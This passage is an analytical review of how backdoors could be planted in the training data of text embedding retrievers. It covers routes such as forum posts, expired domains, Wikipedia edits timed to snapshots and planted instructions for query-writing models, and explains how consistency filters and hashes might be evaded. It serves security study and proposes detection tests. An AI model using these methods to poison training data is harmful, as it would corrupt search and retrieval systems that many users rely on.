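BGE, a family of models from the Beijing Academy of AI, started from similar material. *C-Pack* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes 100 million Chinese pairs from web articles, news sites, the social network Zhihu and the online encyclopedia Baike, plus 200 million English pairs collected in the same way. By April 2024, developers had downloaded BGE models more than 20 million times, so a backdoor in this data could have reached many users. *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google also used the open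 web in its first training stage, pairing titles with passages from a "billion-scale web corpus".

Some newer models depend less on pairs that people wrote. For the first stage of Qwen3 Embedding, Zhang and colleagues took documents from the text used to train the underlying language model and had another model write a query for each. IBM's *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026) combines model-written questions with scraped web pages, public datasets and the company's product documentation. But the training data for *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) still includes forum data, with about 300,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, 39,000 from Reddit and 35,000 from Quora.

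The later training stages use fewer pairs, and many of these come from established datasets. BGE's second stage used 838,465 labelled pairs. Qwen3 Embedding's used 12 million synthetic pairs and about 7 million labelled ones from collections such as Natural Questions, HotpotQA and CodeSearchNet. An outsider can't add pairs to the original versions of these datasets, but might be able to tamper with a copy.

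Each poisoned pair has more influence in a smaller dataset, partly because developers reuse smaller datasets more often. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes typical labelled sets of tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, which developers commonly use for dozens of epochs. Training for 30 epochs would use 500 poisoned pairs 15,000 times in total. E5's first stage lasted about 2.5 epochs, so it would have used the same 500 pairs 1,250 times in total, among 270 million others.

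### What consistency filtering would catch

Many scraped pairs are bad matches, so developers try to remove them before training. Wang and colleagues use a consistency filter. They first train a retriever on all 1.3 billion pairs, then use it to rank each pair's passage against a million random passages. They keep a pair only if its passage ranks first or second, a cut-off they chose after inspecting the data by hand.

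An unrelated passage would have about a two-in-a-million chance of passing the filter by luck. The filter should therefore remove nearly all pairs on unrelated subjects, such as a question about a novelist paired with the page on Pavia Cathedral. Liang and colleagues describe a similar weakness in attacks on image–text models, where a mismatch between picture and caption can expose the poisoned pair.

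A planted document on the right topic is more likely to pass the filter. Suppose 100 of the million random passages are about Alzheimer's disease, and an attacker pairs one planted document with many questions on that topic. For a question about a particular drug, at least two of the 100 passages will probably match better than the planted document, so the filter will remove the pair. For a vague question, the planted document might rank first or second, and the filter would keep the pair. The attacker could be left with fewer pairs and a backdoor that works mainly on vague questions.

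Clean-label pairs should pass filtering about as easily as ordinary good pairs, because their passages do answer the queries. The false passages in TrojanRAG might pass too, since GPT-4 wrote them to fit the questions. In these cases, filtering could help the attacker. Wang and colleagues' filter removed about 79% of all pairs, so if every poisoned pair passed, the training poisoning rate would rise by a factor of 4.8.

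The filter can also fail if the model it uses has learned the backdoor. Wang and colleagues train that model on the unfiltered data, arguing that neural networks learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. This is plausible for accidental errors, which have little in common. But poisoned pairs share a trigger, and often a passage, so the model may learn them much sooner, as the image–text model tested by Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman did. The filter would then keep the poisoned pairs, although a few hundred among 1.3 billion may be too few to cause this.

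Xiao and colleagues reduce this risk by scoring their Chinese pairs with another team's model and dropping those that score below 0.43. That model should give mismatched pairs low scores unless it was trained on the same poisoned source. The 0.43 threshold isn't comparable to the 0.7 used for Qwen3 Embedding because the scores come from different models.

*Nomic Embed* (2024) reports that a fixed threshold discarded good pairs with low similarity, and that retrievers trained on the remaining pairs performed worse than those trained with a ranking filter like E5's. A developer who wants the best retriever therefore has some reason to avoid a strict threshold, even if it would stop more poisoned pairs.

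Language models can check pairs more closely because they read both texts. Lee and colleagues used Gemini to remove examples with wrong positives or negatives from human-labelled datasets. This filtering should catch many mismatched pairs that a vector comparison misses, but few clean-label pairs.

These predictions still need a direct test on text retrievers. Wang and colleagues evaluate their filter by the quality of the resulting model, not by how many deliberately poisoned pairs it removes. In the closest test, by Yang, He and colleagues, filtering with a separate model almost eliminated an attack on image–text models. That is good evidence about mismatched pairs, but the attack didn't use clean-label pairs.

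A useful experiment would add both kinds of poisoned pair to a large scraped dataset, apply several filters and count how many poisoned pairs remain. It should also train a retriever on the filtered data, because a filter that removes 95% of the poisoned pairs could still leave enough to create a backdoor.

### What an attacker could control

An attacker who controls both the query and the passage in a training pair can use any of the designs described earlier, but one who controls only the passage or only the negatives has far fewer options.

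| Route | What the attacker could control | Evidence for the route |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | Query, passage and pairing | Inference from how developers collect pairs |
| Web pages, including expired domains | Title, passage and pairing | Researchers bought domains listed in image datasets and tested poisoned images locally |
| Wikipedia | Section title, passage and pairing, until someone reverts the edit | Researchers estimated success from past edits |
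| Shared datasets on public hubs | Query, passage and pairing | Inference from developers' shared sources |
| Fine-tuning sets from third parties | Query, passage and pairing | Clop and Teglia backdoored a retriever this way in an experiment |
| Documents for model-written queries | Passage, and the query only indirectly | Inference from how developers generate queries |
| Mined hard negatives | Negatives only | Inference from how developers choose negatives |
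| User clicks | Query and pairing, and the passage if the attacker owns the page | Inference from how search companies use clicks |
| Contractors | Usually only the pairing | Inference from how companies label data |

Where the table lists only an inference, the route is based on developers' descriptions of their data. Those descriptions don't show whether an attack would work in practice or whether anyone has tried one.

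### Forum posts and web pages

On a forum, one person with two accounts can write both a question and its reply. Filtering by votes may offer only limited protection. Wang and colleagues removed Reddit comments with a score below 1, but Reddit gives each new comment one point automatically, so a comment that nobody had voted on would have passed.

The attacker's text also has to be among the pairs a developer selects. If UIBK-Embedding's 39,000 Reddit pairs were a random sample from a collection as large as E5's 60 million, an attacker with 1,000 pairs in that collection could expect fewer than one to be chosen. A developer who used the whole collection would include all 1,000, but they would be a tiny share of the 60 million.

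Published attacks on text retrievers used between about a hundred and tens of thousands of poisoned pairs, mostly in training sets much smaller than E5's. E5 was trained in batches of 32,768 pairs. If 300 poisoned pairs survived among its 270 million, only about one batch in 27 would contain any of them. Experiments on other kinds of models suggest that a backdoor can work even when the poisoned share is small, but none of them trained a retriever under these conditions.

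A website owner has more freedom than a forum user because there are no votes or moderators. The owner chooses the title and the text and can publish thousands of pages. *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024) also uses titles and page contents from a large web collection, so this opportunity isn't limited to one model or to English.

E5's developers removed web passages to which a language model assigned low probability. This filter should catch strings of random words, but it might miss passages with grammar mistakes, since Long and colleagues couldn't cleanly separate their planted passages from ordinary text with a similar measure.

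### Buying expired domains

The main study of whether outsiders can reach training data is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). It examines ten image datasets that contain links to pictures instead of the pictures themselves. Users have to download the pictures from their original websites, some of which no longer exist.

When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, someone else can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. A dataset that links to that address still lists the original caption, but anyone who downloads the picture afterward gets the new one. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer and its later users see different content.

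"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" found that an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains and controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05%. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

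The researchers also checked whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. They bought six expired domains for each dataset and counted visitors who requested nearly all the listed pictures. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no pictures, so they did no harm.

To test the effect, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time, although the poisoned images were 0.00025% of the data and the attacker could not change any captions. This is strong evidence that cheap access can be enough to do damage. However, the attack targeted particular pictures and had no trigger. In earlier work, Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 times as many poisoned images for a backdoor as for a targeted attack.

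Text retrievers differ in two ways. E5's web data came from an archive that stores the text itself, so buying a domain after the crawl would not have changed that data. The buyer would have to wait for the next crawl and for a developer to use it. But the buyer would control both the title and the passage, whereas the attacker in Carlini and colleagues' work controlled only the picture.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

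Developers usually train on snapshots of Wikipedia rather than the live site. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but an edit that is online when Wikipedia copies the page stays in that snapshot even if someone reverts it minutes later.

Carlini and colleagues used earlier snapshots of English Wikipedia to predict when each article would next be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. They could do this because Wikipedia began its snapshots on fixed days of the month and copied the articles in a regular order. The researchers then used 18 months of past edits to estimate how long a malicious change would survive.

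"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" conservatively estimates that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would have ended up in the English Wikipedia snapshot. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions were often easier to predict because they took less time to copy.

Carlini and colleagues calculated the 6.5% figure without making any malicious edits. At that rate, an attacker would need about 4,600 edits to get 300 into a snapshot. Wikipedia would probably block the accounts well before then, as they acknowledge. An attacker might do better by choosing articles that few people watch. A backdoor that needs only a few dozen pairs would also be much more realistic than one that needs hundreds.

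Edits to Wikipedia wouldn't have reached every retriever trained on it. Wang and colleagues trained E5 on a copy that another research team had already released, so later edits had no effect on the model.

### What has changed since 2023

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets and suggested adding cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If a downloaded picture's hash differs from the original's, the user can discard the picture. Six of the datasets now provide hashes, and the most popular download tool can check them.

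This protection can reject many harmless pictures. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

Hashes suit text datasets better, because developers can often download the text as one file that doesn't change. But a matching hash shows only that the file is the same as the maintainer's version, so the hash would still match if the maintainer had already collected a poisoned page.

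For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in a random order, or delaying each snapshot so that moderators could correct it. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but it is unclear whether it has adopted either proposal. Common Crawl is harder to protect because nobody reviews changes to the whole web. The study's prices and percentages date from 2022 and 2023, so they indicate the scale of the problem then, not what an attack would cost now.

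### Shared datasets and private suppliers

Many developers reuse collections that others have assembled. The makers of Sentence Transformers, a widely used software library, published one such collection on the public hub Hugging Face. This collection supplied part of E5's smallest category of pairs and 20% of the 8 million texts used to train the models in *Jasper and Stella* (2024). The papers on Nomic Embed and Multilingual E5 also cite it.

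Someone who could change this collection might therefore reach several models at once. They would need to take over a maintainer's account or persuade a maintainer to accept bad data, which is harder than posting on a forum. The hashes that Carlini and colleagues recommend wouldn't help, because they work only if the maintainer is honest. Publishing a new dataset is easier, but developers have to choose to use it.

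The damage a shared dataset could do also depends on the training method. Jasper and Stella learn by distillation, so a false pairing should have little effect on them, as with EmbeddingGemma 2.

A fine-tuning set from a third party gives an attacker the most direct control, as in Clop and Teglia's experiment. The buyer may have no other data on the subject, and the set may be small enough that a few hundred poisoned pairs make up a noticeable share of it. Developers can inspect such a set before training, but outsiders often can't. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), for example, combines public datasets with private ones that contracts forbid its developers to disclose. Nothing suggests that anyone has poisoned this data, but independent researchers cannot check.

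Company reviews may not look for poisoning. Before using any data, IBM's Granite team reviews its licence and intended use and checks it for sensitive information. These checks could expose a suspicious supplier, but they don't test whether one document appears as the answer to hundreds of unrelated questions.

### Documents for model-written queries

When a language model writes the queries, an outsider can supply only the documents. For Qwen3 Embedding, the language model first chose a type of question, a difficulty and a character who might be interested in the document. It then wrote a query from that character's point of view. An attacker who supplied the document couldn't know the query's exact wording in advance.

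Using a language model to write the training queries should defeat several of the triggers described earlier, because the model is unlikely to copy grammar mistakes from a document into its query or to insert a rare string such as "cf". Developers may also remove strange queries. Lee and colleagues used Gemini to filter out unrealistic ones, and the Granite team had a language model score how human each query sounded.

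A topic is easier to carry over, since a page about Alzheimer's disease will usually produce a question about it. But the page will normally answer that question, so the pair is relevant, not mismatched. Such a pair might teach the retriever to favour the attacker's writing style on that topic, a much weaker effect than making one document rank first for every question.

A document could also contain instructions for the model that writes the queries. If the model followed them, the attacker would gain some control over the query as well. This is plausible because generators sometimes follow instructions in retrieved text, but a query that didn't fit its document would still have to pass the developer's filters.

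The number of pairs is another obstacle, since Zhang and colleagues made about 150 million. The attacker's pages would also have to enter the language model's training text and then be selected for query writing.

### Hard negatives

An outsider who can add text to the collection that developers search for hard negatives might get that text used as a hard negative. This would be counterproductive for most backdoors, because training would make the retriever rank the attacker's passage lower.

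The route makes more sense for an attacker who wants to hide someone else's passage. They could plant similar text and hope that training pushes both away from the query. However, the right passage is usually also the positive for that query, so training would also pull it toward the query, which would work against the attack.

Developers also remove negatives that look too much like correct answers. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which retrieves images of pages, accepts a negative only if its similarity to the query is below 95% of the positive's. *UIBK-Embedding* scores candidates with a second model that reads the query and passage together, and keeps only those that score clearly below the positive. It added 3.59 million negatives this way, but a close copy of the right answer would probably not be among them.

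Lee and colleagues choose negatives even more cautiously. They retrieve the passages nearest to a query, have Gemini score how well each one answers it, and use the lowest-scoring passage as the negative. To plant a negative, an attacker would have to write a passage that the retriever places near the query but Gemini scores lower than the other retrieved passages.

### Clicks and paid labels

Search companies can also get training pairs from their users' searches and clicks. If someone searches for a phrase and clicks on a page, the company can treat the two as a match. An attacker could create a pair by repeatedly searching for a chosen phrase and clicking on a chosen page. If the page is on their own site, they could also write the passage.

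The largest example is a ranker, a model that reorders results after retrieval, rather than a retriever. *Pre-trained Language Model based Ranking in Baidu Search* (2021) describes training one on three months of search logs, with 538 million queries and almost 3 billion query–document pairs. Clicks can also train dense retrievers. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes a comparison system that leaves the encoder unchanged and trains a small added layer on both the query and document sides, using searches and the web addresses that users clicked. Training processed about 197 million queries, counting repeats.

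A thousand false clicks would be a negligible share of Baidu's data, but they could still matter for a phrase that hardly anyone else types, since few honest clicks would compete with them. Baidu's team used 73,530 human-labelled pairs to correct the click data, which might reduce the effect of false clicks. Companies have also long had reasons to detect automated clicking, though clicks by a small number of real people would be harder to spot.

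Contractors provide fewer labels, but developers trust them more. Baidu's crowd workers labelled about 9.7 million training pairs for 469,115 queries. A worker who supplied 0.1% of the labels would have judged about 9,700 pairs. That worker couldn't normally choose the query or write the document, so they could only mark an irrelevant result as relevant when it appeared. An attacker would struggle to tie a trigger to one document without also getting that document into the results.

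A few false labels might go unnoticed, because honest workers make mistakes too. Lee and colleagues found mislabelled positives and negatives in many human-labelled datasets. The attack would be harder if several workers labelled each pair or a language model checked the labels.

### Possible attacks and observed ones

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They searched two datasets for signs of one, looking for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures.

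In Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images, a comparison of how similar the pictures looked found only one larger domain that matched this pattern. Its new owner was a company that buys expired domains, and every request for a picture returned an advertisement. This shows that unrelated content can enter training data without a deliberate attack on a model.

Researchers found no suspicious domain in LAION-400M, but their search was limited. About 4.2 million domains hosted at least one changed picture, and the researchers examined only a few thousand of these, including the 700 with the most changes. They could easily have missed an attacker who had altered a few hundred pictures on an obscure site.

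The evidence on retriever backdoors comes from experiments in which Long, Clop, Cheng, Xu and their colleagues built the backdoors themselves. The survey of secure RAG by Xu and colleagues covers research papers, not incidents, so it can't show whether anyone has used such a backdoor against a real system. Only four of its 56 defence papers focus mainly on the integrity and origin of the stored knowledge, which suggests that defenders have paid little attention to where text comes from. Even that work covers the searched collection more than the training pairs.

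To confirm a real case, investigators would need to find the poisoned pairs in the training data and then show that a retriever trained without them no longer returns the malicious page for triggered queries. Finding the page near the top of search results would not be enough, because its author might have written it to match the query without anyone having changed the retriever.

Outsiders can check training data for backdoors only when the data is available. Training pairs for BGE and Nomic Embed are public, so researchers could search them for passages that appear with unusually many unrelated queries. This search would take little effort and could find mismatched pairs that tie a trigger to one document. It wouldn't find clean-label pairs, and outsiders can't run it on a company's private data.
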